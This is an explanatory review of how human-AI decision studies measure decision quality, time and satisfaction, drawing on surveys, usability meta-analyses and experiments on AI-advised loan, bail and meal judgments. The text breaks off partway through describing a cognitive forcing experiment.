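# Efficacy, efficiency and satisfaction as outcome measures in human-AI decision research

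## What do efficacy, efficiency and satisfaction mean in a human-AI decision study?

Human-AI decision research studies people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. For example, a judge ruling on bail may see a computed risk score for the defendant, a radiologist may see a program's reading of a scan, and a loan officer may see an estimate of whether an applicant will repay. Each of them can follow the advice or ignore it. Researchers run experiments to find out how the advice affects the decisions and the people who make them.

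A human-AI decision study can measure three kinds of outcome. Efficacy is the quality of the decisions. Efficiency is the time, effort or money that the decisions take. Task satisfaction is how the decision-maker experiences the work, including how mentally demanding it is. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Lai, Chen and colleagues used this division to sort the measures in more than 100 papers, and judged that the field leaned towards measuring efficacy.

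### The standard experiment

Participants decide a series of cases whose right answers the researchers already know. One group sees only the case file, while another also sees the AI's advice. The researchers compare the two groups, and they also score the AI's advice on its own for the same cases. This AI-only baseline takes almost no extra work, because the advice already exists.

This literature calls a person using AI advice a human-AI team, even when the person is only reading a score off a screen. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

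In an early example, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen trained a model on the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial. The model used five facts about each defendant, such as age and number of prior arrests, to predict who would be rearrested or miss a court date. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then made the same predictions with or without the model's help. A parallel version of the study used loan applications.

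Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, or whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. The "right answers" in these experiments therefore cover only released defendants and approved applicants, who are just some of the people a real judge or loan officer must decide about.

Other researchers recruit professionals. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's score as a probability. Three more groups learned only whether the score was above their group's cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants with the 50% cut-off were six percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and four points more accurate than the group that saw the probability.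 They also decided about 7% faster than the probability group.

Experiments differ in when the advice appears. In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the advice together. In a sequential design, the person answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found the sequential design in 20 and the concurrent design in four, since some papers used both. The review selected studies that measure whether people rely on advice appropriately, and most such measures need a first answer to compare with the second, so the sequential design may well be less dominant in other studies.

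### Efficacy

The usual measure is accuracy, the percentage of cases that the person gets right. It treats all mistakes alike, which can mislead when one answer is rare. If 5 scans in 100 show a tumour, a reader who calls every scan clear is 95% accurate but misses every tumour.

Researchers therefore borrow finer measures from machine learning. Suppose an officer has to flag the applicants who will default. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who do default. Recall is the share of defaulters whom the officer flags. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the officer flags. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the officer does not flag, so it equals one minus recall. The bank loses a good customer through a false positive and the loan through a false negative, and a bank that cares more about one of these errors needs to see the two rates separately.

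All of these measures assume a yes-or-no answer. When participants give a probability instead, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An officer who gives a 70% chance of default to someone who then repays scores 0.7² = 0.49 on that case. If the applicant had defaulted, the score would have been 0.3² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Some studies instead report one minus the squared error, which turns the 0.49 into 0.51 and makes higher scores better. Lai and colleagues give the formula in that form when they describe Green and Chen's experiments. Whether a rise in the score is an improvement depends on which version a paper uses.

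Participants can also rate their own accuracy or their confidence in each decision. These ratings are about efficacy but do not measure it. Green and Chen, for example, found that their participants could not effectively evaluate the accuracy of their own predictions.

### Efficiency

Most researchers who measure efficiency record the time each decision takes. The alternative is to fix the time and count the cases participants complete. None of the papers in the 2021 survey asked participants how efficient they felt, although Lai and colleagues note that usability testers commonly do.

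Time is only part of the cost. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied people who worked with chatbots and AI agents, and they counted the text that passed between the two sides. Their unit was the token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes:

interaction cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens

The user's effort is measured in tokens, with the AI's tokens counted at half weight because people read faster than they write. Among travel-planning sessions with the top quality rating, this effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, a seventyfold difference that a measure of quality alone would miss. The difference may be a different size in decision studies, where the user chooses between approve and deny, but the method could still apply wherever the AI gives its advice in conversation.

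### Task satisfaction, and what belongs to the AI instead

Researchers mostly measure task satisfaction with a questionnaire at the end. Participants rate their satisfaction with the process, their frustration, their workload, or the mental demand of the task. Researchers treat high demand as a sign of lower satisfaction, which is a reasonable default. But some people enjoy hard work, so a low score for mental demand doesn't prove that participants liked the task.

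All three outcomes concern the decision task. A second group of measures covers whether people understand the AI, trust it and like using it (system satisfaction). An officer can find the tool pleasant and helpful but dislike a job that now consists of checking its output. The two groups overlap in practice, and the survey includes frustration in both.

Each family contains objective measures, which researchers take from behaviour or results, and subjective ones, which participants report about themselves. The table gives the main examples from Lai and colleagues.

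| Outcome | Objective measures | Subjective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Accuracy, precision, recall, false positive and false negative rates, Brier score | Self-rated accuracy, confidence in the decisions |
| Efficiency | Time per decision, number of cases in a fixed time | None in the survey |
| Task satisfaction | Number of words in written feedback (one study) | Satisfaction with the process, frustration, workload, mental demand |
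| Understanding of the AI | Predicting the AI's output on new cases, quizzes | Self-rated understanding |
| Trust in the AI | How often people accept its advice or switch to it | Self-rated trust, willingness to use it |
| System satisfaction | Time spent with the application (one study) | Usefulness, ease of use, liking |

The row for trust doesn't show that researchers disagree about whether trust and reliance are separate concepts. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An officer with a queue of applicants may accept advice she doesn't trust, because she has no time to check it. Raees and Papangelis treat the two as separate constructs for this reason.

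They also distinguish reliance in general from appropriate reliance. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can't detect these errors just from how often people agree with the AI, or from final accuracy alone. In a sequential design, people answer before they see the AI's advice, so researchers can count how often someone who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often someone who started out right rejected bad advice.

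How to interpret time spent depends on why people are using the system. In a decision study, more time counts as lower efficiency. In the one study with an objective measure of system satisfaction, which used a drawing game, more time with the application counted as a sign that people were enjoying it.

Offering people choices with money at stake is another objective way to find out what they like. Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose how the AI's score would appear, and over half preferred either a simple above-or-below signal or no AI at all to the full probability. Those who chose the simple signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case to have it. Because these choices concern the tool, they are evidence about system satisfaction, not about whether participants enjoyed assessing loans.

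### Where the three outcomes come from

The scheme is older than human-AI decision research and comes from usability research, the study of how well people can use a product or system. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard ISO 9241-11, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an earlier edition in 1998 and confirmed the 2018 text as current in 2023.

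The ISO standard uses "effectiveness" for what researchers studying human-AI decisions call "efficacy", and defines it as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Completeness is mostly irrelevant in decision experiments, since participants usually have to answer every case. Efficiency is "resources used in relation to the results achieved", and the typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.

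ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not as a property of the product. By the same logic, an AI adviser has no fixed effect on efficacy, because the effect a study measures depends on its participants, cases and display. ISO also lists human effort as a resource, which would put a rating of mental effort under efficiency, but Lai and colleagues put it under satisfaction. Two papers can therefore report the same questionnaire item under different headings.

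Hornbæk (2006), in *Current practice in measuring usability*, sorted the measures of 180 usability studies into the three ISO groups. He used the 1998 edition, which described satisfaction more narrowly, as positive attitudes and freedom from discomfort. He found that in 22% of the studies, researchers neither measured nor tried to control for effectiveness, the outcome that researchers on AI advice now measure first.

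### Better than whom?

An outcome is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the standard experiment allows two. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where the human-AI team does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Other papers call synergy "complementarity". Testing for it requires results for the person, the AI and the team, and Vaccaro and colleagues excluded studies that lacked any of the three.

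The appropriate comparison depends on which alternatives to the human-AI team are feasible in practice. If law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI decide alone, the realistic alternative is an unaided person, and the relevant test is augmentation, meaning whether the team outperforms that person. If the AI could decide by itself, a team that performs worse than the AI is hard to justify on performance alone.

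An invented example shows how the outcomes and comparisons interact. A bank tries four arrangements on 100 loan applications whose results it already knows. In Team A, the officer sees the AI's advice at once. In Team B, the officer decides first, then sees the advice and can revise the decision. Officers rate their satisfaction with the work from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement (invented data) | Correct decisions out of 100 | Seconds per application | Task satisfaction out of 7 |
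|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 75 | 120 | 5.0 |
| AI alone | 85 | Negligible | None |
| Team A: advice at once | 82 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Team B: officer decides first | 84 | 150 | 4.5 |

In a real study of this size, a gap of one or two decisions could easily be due to chance, but we can treat the numbers here as exact.

The AI alone ranks first on efficacy, followed by Team B, Team A and the officer alone. It is also the fastest, so it ranks first on efficiency, followed by Team A, the officer alone and Team B. The AI alone has no satisfaction score because no person is doing the work. Among the other three, Team A ranks first on satisfaction, then the officer alone, then Team B, which happens to be the same order as on efficiency.

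Team B is second on efficacy and last on efficiency and satisfaction. It is still last on efficiency if we divide time by results, as the ISO definition suggests. Team B takes about 179 seconds per correct decision, compared with 160 for the officer alone and 73 for Team A.

Both teams show augmentation on efficacy, since 82 and 84 are more than 75. Neither shows synergy, since the AI alone gets 85. Augmentation and synergy fit the other outcomes less well. Team A is faster than the unaided officer, but no team that includes a person reading a file will be faster than software, so synergy on time is practically impossible. Satisfaction has no AI baseline, so the teams can only be compared with the officer alone. Team A scores half a point higher than the officer, and Team B scores half a point lower.

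## Has research favoured decision performance over decision makers' experience?

Unlike the bank in the invented example, published studies rarely measure accuracy, time and satisfaction together. The survey by Lai and colleagues lists 51 papers in its table of measures for the decision task. Of these, 41 measured the quality of the decisions, 17 measured time, 12 measured how participants experienced the work, and only two measured all three.

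Up to 2021, researchers favoured performance over the experience of deciding. In 46 papers they asked participants about the AI, for example whether they trusted it or found it useful, but they seldom asked about the work itself.

### How Lai and colleagues chose their papers

Lai and colleagues began with papers they already knew and then looked through the proceedings of seven conferences from 2018 to 2021. Three of these focus on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Another three focus on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and one covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The team also followed citations to and from the papers they had found. This gave them more than 130 papers, and over 80 remained after they discarded those outside their scope. (The abstract says over 100, and they don't explain the difference.)

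To qualify, a paper had to report an evaluation with human participants and a decision task. Lai and colleagues left out exploratory studies of what users need and studies in which people debugged a model, created something with an AI or played a game. One author noted each paper's tasks, AI systems and measures. The whole team then grouped similar entries and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

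They attribute the focus on efficacy, at the expense of efficiency and satisfaction, to "a deep value of the field", which puts better decisions ahead of the experience of the people making them. They also concede that some decisions don't need to be fast.

Their method could easily miss research on experience. They counted only quantitative measures, but researchers often learn about experience from interviews and open questions. Lai and colleagues cite 11 papers that collected such material. If a radiologist told an interviewer that the AI had made her job tedious, her comment would not appear in their table of measures.

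The team did not search journals in medicine, economics or management, so papers from those fields were included only if the team found them through citations or already knew them. The only paper in the survey that directly measured satisfaction with the process came from a management journal. In that paper, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied whether people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. A wider search might have found more papers like it.

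Lai and colleagues also pooled all the years, so their results can't tell us whether the focus on efficacy was growing or shrinking.

### Counting the measures

Lai and colleagues give no totals for the three outcomes, so the figures below are our counts of the distinct papers they cite for each kind of measure.

| What researchers measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Decision quality, by any measure | 41 |
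| Accuracy or error rate | 27 |
| Time, or number of cases completed | 17 |
| Experience of the work, by any measure | 12 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 1 |
| Opinions of the AI, by any self-reported measure | 46 |

Many papers used several measures, so they appear in more than one row. About half of the papers measured decision quality, a fifth measured time and a seventh measured the experience of the work. These shares assume that exactly 80 papers were in scope. The actual number was "over 80", so the true shares are slightly lower.

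The count for decision quality is too low. In their text, Lai and colleagues name seven papers that measured accuracy but are missing from the accuracy row of their table. Adding these raises the accuracy count from 27 to 34 and the count for any measure of decision quality from 41 to 46. One of the seven also measured time and the length of participants' written feedback, so three papers would then cover all three outcomes. Another four papers measured overreliance or underreliance, which Lai and colleagues file under trust in the AI. Researchers can't calculate either without knowing the right answers, so these papers could fairly count under decision quality as well, which would bring that total to 50.

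The count for experience could also rise to 15 if it included three more papers that recorded frustration with the system or the workload of reading its explanations. Lai and colleagues classify these measures as opinions of the AI. On the most generous count for each side, researchers still measured decision quality more than three times as often as the experience of deciding.

Of the original 12 papers that measured experience, ten measured burdens such as mental demand, workload, frustration or difficulty. Dietvorst and colleagues measured satisfaction and confidence in the process, and one other team counted words of feedback. The research therefore provided some evidence about whether AI advice made the work harder, but very little about whether people enjoyed it or found it worthwhile.

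Of the 46 papers that measured participants' opinions of the AI, 36 did not measure how participants found the task. The contrast is sharpest for satisfaction, where seven papers measured general satisfaction with the AI and one measured satisfaction with the process of deciding. Lai and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the experience of the work, but the field did not neglect subjective measures in general.

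### Reviews since 2021

Most research on people and AI is newer than the survey. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) collects 31,741 papers from the whole field, and the number per year rises from 1,154 in 2021 to 8,743 in 2025. The balance of outcomes that studies measure could have changed a great deal in that time.

Reviews of narrower areas give mixed evidence. In 2024, Buschmeyer and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of experts and found too little research on psychological load, which agrees with the earlier survey. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used subjective measures alongside objective ones. Because they selected studies that used objective measures, their sample can't show how often researchers rely on subjective measures alone. Their count also includes any subjective measure, so it doesn't show how many researchers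 asked about the work and how many asked only about trust in the AI.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, Sperrle and colleagues found in 2021 that most evaluations of human-AI collaboration were small and favoured qualitative over quantitative outcomes. This is compatible with Lai and colleagues' finding, despite the apparent conflict, because Lai and colleagues compared quantitative measures with one another. Researchers can conduct many interviews and still use questionnaires and logs mainly to measure performance. Interviews can also be about performance, so favouring qualitative methods doesn't necessarily mean favouring the study of experience.

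Vaccaro and colleagues observed in 2024 that human-subject research on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, tended to focus on attitudes and user experience. Their own sample can't be used to estimate how common this is, because every experiment in it reported performance. Still, their observation suggests that the focus on efficacy is specific to research on tasks in which people choose between answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong.

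The largest recent count comes from the *Atlas*. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used a language model to extract each paper's findings as short claims, such as "transparency increases trust". They then grouped 99,504 claims about relationships between two or more things by the human outcome involved. The table gives the five largest groups. For the last column, we multiplied each group's total by the share of its claims that came from controlled experiments.

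| Outcome | Claims | Share of sorted claims | Claims from controlled experiments (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of the AI, such as trust and perceived usefulness | 22,636 | 23% | 9,900 |
| Acceptance, such as intention to use the AI and reliance on it | 21,191 | 21% | 6,300 |
| Performance, such as diagnostic accuracy and completion time | 19,078 | 19% | 9,400 |
| Psychological states, such as cognitive load and anxiety | 12,837 | 13% | 5,300 |
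| Interaction quality, such as user satisfaction and engagement | 6,955 | 7% | 2,700 |

Opinions and acceptance of the AI together make up 44% of the claims, more than twice the share of performance. Trust alone is the outcome of 3,234 claims, more than any other single concept. The pattern is similar in the older survey, where researchers asked about the tool far more often than about the work. Among controlled experiments, which are most similar to the studies in this literature, performance is nearly as common an outcome as opinions of the AI.

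Psychological states are the nearest match in the *Atlas* to task satisfaction. It has about two claims about them for every three about performance, whereas the older survey had 12 papers on satisfaction and 41 on performance. The two counts measure different things, so the difference can't be read directly as progress. The *Atlas* covers all kinds of human-AI interaction, including companion chatbots, and anxiety or loneliness among chatbot users has little to do with the experience of approving loans. It also counts claims rather than papers, so a paper with ten findings about anxiety counts ten times.

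The performance group combines accuracy with completion time, so its figures don't separate efficacy from efficiency. The sorting also leaves out 95,767 claims that compare conditions. A result such as "accuracy was higher with AI than without it" would naturally be stated this way, so performance's true share could be quite a bit higher. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used only open-access papers, and they list expert checks of the extracted claims as future work.

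Archiwaranguprok and colleagues searched the collection for groups of participants in which AI assistance had a good effect on performance but a bad effect on a psychological state. They found nine, each in a different paper. Judged on performance alone, all nine would have looked like successes. We can't tell from nine papers how common the combination is, partly because a search like this finds only studies that measured both outcomes.

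### Labelled data and short experiments

Researchers probably focus on efficacy partly because they choose tasks for which data already exist. Lai and colleagues attribute the many experiments on predicting whether a defendant will reoffend to the popularity of two public datasets. They found relatively little work on AI assistance in hiring, despite public worry about it, because suitable datasets were missing.

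A dataset of this kind records what happened in each case, so researchers can score every participant's answer with no extra work. It doesn't record how a judge felt about deciding the case. Some of the tasks aren't part of anyone's job, so there would be little point in asking whether AI made the work more satisfying. In several of the surveyed papers, for example, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, because a well-known dataset contains the answer.

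The observation about generative AI fits this explanation. A story or a marketing slogan has no correct answer, which makes it hard to score, so researchers may turn to users' opinions instead. Lai and colleagues make a similar point about subjective decisions, such as whether a song recommendation is good, for which human performance may be a poor measure.

But data availability can't fully explain the pattern. Software can log the time of every click, so time is as easy to measure as accuracy, yet only 17 papers report it. Satisfaction is easy to measure too. In 36 papers, researchers already asked participants about the AI and could have added a question about the work. They probably left it out because it wasn't what they wanted to know.

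The length of the experiments may also matter. Lai and colleagues argue that experiments made up of separate decisions leave out how people learn to use a system, their other work, and how their experience changes with repeated use. Participants are also rarely the people who would do the job. Experts seldom took part in the surveyed studies, even though many of the tasks called for expertise, and Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of the 22 more recent studies they reviewed.

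A crowdworker who judges loan applications for half an hour can say whether the task was tiring, but not whether a loan officer would find the job duller after a year of checking an AI's output or would miss making the decisions. Researchers running this kind of experiment therefore have good reason not to ask about these longer-term effects. A longer study at a real workplace could measure them, but it costs more and gives the researcher less control.

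Lai and colleagues blame datasets for the choice of tasks, and short experiments for a narrow choice of AI features to study. It is fairly natural to infer that the same habits also shaped the choice of outcomes, though they don't make this link.

Researchers may have asked participants so many questions about the AI because much of the literature tests explanations, which are displays meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. Someone who has invented a new kind of explanation will want to know whether it helps people understand the model and whether they trust it. Researchers studying fairness likewise ask whether the AI seems fair. This focus on evaluating the technology accounts for the pattern better than a general lack of interest in participants, since researchers did ask them plenty of questions.

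### The values of machine-learning research

Lai and colleagues attribute the neglect of experience to the field valuing performance more. They cite an early version of *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) as support.

Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented some property of the work as desirable. They started from a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and found 59 values.

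Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. This finding is fairly convincing because the team looked for ethical values from the start. They also found that 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need or impact.

Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed moderately on which values each paper contained, with a kappa of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They agreed more closely on how the values ranked across all the papers, scoring 0.80 out of 1. The exact percentages could change with other annotators, but performance would very likely stay near the top. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so the figures reflect what the field rewards, and a typical paper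 may differ.

Birhane and colleagues use "efficiency" in a different sense from Lai and colleagues, so the high figure for efficiency does not necessarily contradict Lai and colleagues' finding that researchers gave it less attention. In machine learning, an efficient model needs less data, memory, energy or training time. Birhane and colleagues found that authors mostly praised efficiency because it allowed them to build larger systems. A faster model may not save a loan officer any time if she still has to read the file.

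Birhane and colleagues' results show that machine-learning researchers prize performance. It is less clear whether this caused the imbalance in studies of human decisions. The seven conferences that Lai and colleagues searched don't include NeurIPS or ICML, and they left out NeurIPS because few of its papers involve human participants. For this explanation to hold, researchers in HCI and natural language processing would have to have adopted the values of machine-learning researchers. This is plausible, since many of them evaluate techniques that machine-learning researchers invented, but Birhane and colleagues didn't study it.

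Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts published in 86 venues between 2013 and 2022. Abstracts from AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Abstracts from HCI and other interdisciplinary fields were more likely than those from traditional computer science to mention openness, and less likely to mention simplicity, efficiency and novelty.

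Performance is missing from that list of differences, so the results don't show that HCI researchers care less about it. Jiang and colleagues also found that interdisciplinary fields as a group put more emphasis on performance as the decade went on, which would fit the idea that machine learning's values were spreading. But "performance" in an HCI abstract may refer to how well people did rather than how well a model did, and a word list can't reliably distinguish the two. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods on the papers they studied and rejected them because they missed values that authors expressed more subtly. Jiang and colleagues report decent accuracy for their word lists, although they tested them on single sentences.

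The papers that Lai and colleagues collected could be used for a more direct test. If the values of machine learning are responsible, papers from language-processing conferences should measure experience less often than those from HCI conferences. If the type of task matters more, the difference between venues should shrink among papers that used the same datasets. Their tables list the papers behind every measure but don't break the measures down by venue.

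## Can one of the three outcomes stand in for the others?

Only two or three of the surveyed papers measured all three outcomes, which is far too few to test whether the outcomes are closely correlated. If they were, the gaps that Lai and colleagues found would matter little, because a researcher could assume that participants who decided accurately had also worked quickly and been satisfied with the work.

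Usability researchers have much more data on this question. In their studies, people who do better on one outcome tend to do slightly better on the others, but the correlation is usually too weak for one measure to replace another. With AI advice, the relationship can even reverse. In one experiment, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the display they liked less.

### Time and quality in a search experiment

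In *Measuring Usability*, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) studied 87 computer science students who answered 20 questions about programming a graphical interface. One question was which component a programmer should use for radio buttons, which let a user pick exactly one option. The students looked up the answers in long manuals, sometimes on paper and sometimes with one of four versions of a search program. One of the researchers graded each answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (brilliant).

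After exclusions, the team had 1,555 answers from 83 students. The correlation between time and grade was −0.156, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Answers that took longer got slightly lower grades on average. Time can account for about 2% of the variation in grades, a share found by squaring the correlation.

An overall figure like this could hide stronger links for particular questions or students, so the team also tested each question and each student separately. They found no significant correlation for 17 of the 20 questions or for 71 of the 83 students. The student result is weaker evidence because each student gave at most 20 answers, so only a correlation of about 0.45 or more could reach significance.

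The students also did three programming tasks and said which way of searching they preferred. They overwhelmingly chose the version of the program that included every search tool, although they hadn't performed best with it. Students using that version had averaged 31 minutes on the 20 questions, compared with 16 minutes for those using the paper manuals.

Frøkjær and his co-authors argue that time can fairly summarize performance on routine tasks, where nearly everyone who finishes gets a good result. On complex tasks, a person can finish quickly and be wrong, as when a loan officer approves a bad application in seconds.

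They then looked at 19 studies of complex tasks from three years of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Eight studies measured all three outcomes, seven measured two and four measured one. One of the 11 incomplete studies tested software for playing videos faster and measured the time saved, but not how well viewers understood the videos. The researchers concluded that developers could choose the simplest version because the versions saved similar amounts of time, even though several participants had said that slow responses and coarse speed settings affected how they used the software.

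### Two larger studies that disagree

For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data. They received 73 usable datasets, which let them calculate correlations that the original papers had left out.

With every measure scored so that higher meant better, the average correlation was 0.247 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.196 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. The measures in these pairs therefore shared about 6%, 4% and 3% of their variation, respectively. A researcher could learn very little about how well users had done from their satisfaction alone.

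Still, each of the three correlations was positive in more than 80% of the studies that allowed the comparison, and the interfaces people preferred were about 20% faster. So the better-liked interface was usually also the faster one.

Badly written questionnaires can weaken a correlation, but they probably don't explain much here. Questionnaires that researchers wrote themselves had an average reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Correcting for that would raise the correlation between efficiency and satisfaction only from 0.196 to about 0.23.

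Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much stronger correlations. They gathered data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software. A typical test had about ten users, who each tried about ten tasks, such as filing an expense report. The table compares the two sets of results, with squared correlations in brackets. Signs are changed where needed so that a positive correlation means better results on one measure go with better results on the other.

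| Pair of outcomes | Hornbæk and Law | Sauro and Lewis, satisfaction rated after each task | Sauro and Lewis, satisfaction rated after the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 (6%) | Completion and time: 0.46 (21%); errors and time: 0.60 (36%) | Not applicable |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 (4%) | Time: 0.47 (22%) | Time: 0.25 (6%) |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 (3%) | Completion: 0.51 (26%); errors: 0.44 (19%) | Completion: 0.24 (6%); errors: 0.16 (3%) |

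Much of the disagreement about satisfaction comes from when researchers asked users for ratings. Sauro and Lewis found high correlations when users rated each task just after finishing it. When users rated the product at the end of the test, the correlations were lower, close to those of Hornbæk and Law, whose studies mostly measured satisfaction once or twice per participant. Sauro and Lewis suggest that a final rating also reflects things outside the test, such as the brand or past use of the product.

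The correlation between effectiveness and efficiency depends on what counts as an error. Hornbæk and Law separated slips made while doing a task from errors in the final result. Slips had a correlation of 0.441 with efficiency, compared with only 0.155 for errors in the result. This makes sense because someone who opens the wrong menu loses time going back. Sauro and Lewis counted both kinds together and say that slips are far more common in ordinary usability tests.

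A wrong decision about a loan is an error in the final result, and it adds no time to the officer's work. The lower figure, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation, is therefore the better guide for decision research. Hornbæk and Law also included six studies in which researchers graded the quality of the outcome or asked an expert to assess it. None of the six showed a significant link between quality and efficiency.

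The level of analysis explains another part of the gap. When Sauro and Lewis correlated individual task attempts, the average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.42. When they first averaged all users on each task and then correlated the task averages, it was 0.67. Averaging removes much of the chance variation between people and leaves mostly the difference between easy and hard tasks, and hard tasks tend to be slow, error-prone and annoying all at once. But even 0.42 is well above Hornbæk and Law's figures, so the narrower range of tasks and measures probably matters too.

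Correlations like these can also mislead someone choosing between designs. Suppose half of the 100 applications in the invented bank example are easy and half are hard.

| Arrangement (invented data) | 50 easy applications | 50 hard applications | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: advice at once | 47 correct, 40 seconds each | 35 correct, 80 seconds each | 82 correct, 60 seconds each |
| Team B: officer decides first | 48 correct, 100 seconds each | 36 correct, 200 seconds each | 84 correct, 150 seconds each |

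Within each team, quick decisions are more often right, because easy applications take less time and are less likely to be decided wrongly. But the slower team is more accurate. The bank therefore could not use a strong correlation between speed and accuracy across cases to judge whether a faster design would improve its decisions.

### One trait or several parts?

Researchers also disagree about whether usability is a single trait or a sum of separate parts. If it is a single trait that every measure reflects (a reflective construct), a study that drops one measure loses some precision but still measures the same thing. If it is a sum of parts (a formative construct), one part doesn't reveal the others, just as a holiday's hotel bill doesn't reveal the price of the flights. A study that leaves out a part has then measured something else.

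In 2018, Noam Tractinsky argued that usability is an umbrella term for diverse things and that researchers should replace it with narrower concepts. Lewis, Sauro's co-author, defended the idea of a common trait in *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* He used data from the 325 people in the 2009 collection who had results on all five measures: completion, time, errors and the two kinds of satisfaction rating. A single component could account for 54% of the variation in these measures.

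This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method puts as much variation as possible into the first component. A second analysis found two factors, with completion, time and errors in one and the satisfaction ratings in the other. So even the data that best support a single trait suggest measuring at least one objective and one subjective outcome.

Lewis finds it plausible that people who use a well-designed system will succeed, work quickly and be aware enough of this to feel satisfied. That seems reasonable for expense reports, since someone who can't submit the form will usually notice. But a loan officer who accepts bad advice has no sign that anything is wrong. A loan she approves may not default for years, and she never finds out if she wrongly refuses one. Accepting the advice was also quick and easy, so she may well be satisfied.

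For decisions with AI advice, it is therefore safer to treat the three outcomes as separate. Frøkjær and his co-authors recommend the same for usability in general, unless studies of a particular field show that the outcomes are correlated.

### Preferring the display that lets more errors through

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people prefer the AI display that helps them most. Participants judged from photos whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it in one of two ways. One display showed four photos of meals the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

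In the main group, 65 people used both displays. Most preferred the ingredient list to the photos (63%), trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with the two displays, answering 81% of questions correctly with the list and 78% with the photos. When the AI was wrong, they answered 48% correctly with the list and 63% with the photos.

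Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays, so choosing the one participants preferred would not necessarily have lowered it in this experiment. But participants caught fewer of the AI's errors with that display. The sample was small and the task unusual, though the team repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

Another 183 people did a proxy task, a simpler task that researchers use in place of the real decision. They saw the explanations and predicted the AI's answer, without having to judge the meal themselves. They predicted equally well with both displays (64%), and 62% preferred the photos. The proxy task therefore did not reveal the difference in catching errors, and the preference was the opposite of the one people had when making the real decision.

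Buçinca, Lin and colleagues think this happened because people can't do the proxy task without studying the explanation, whereas people who only have to judge a meal can skip it. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photos, which was also the preference in the proxy task. Eleven people are too few to settle much, but the result raises the possibility that asking participants to talk about their decisions changes which design they like.

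### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip the explanations, a designer could try to make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 crowdworkers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photo of a meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

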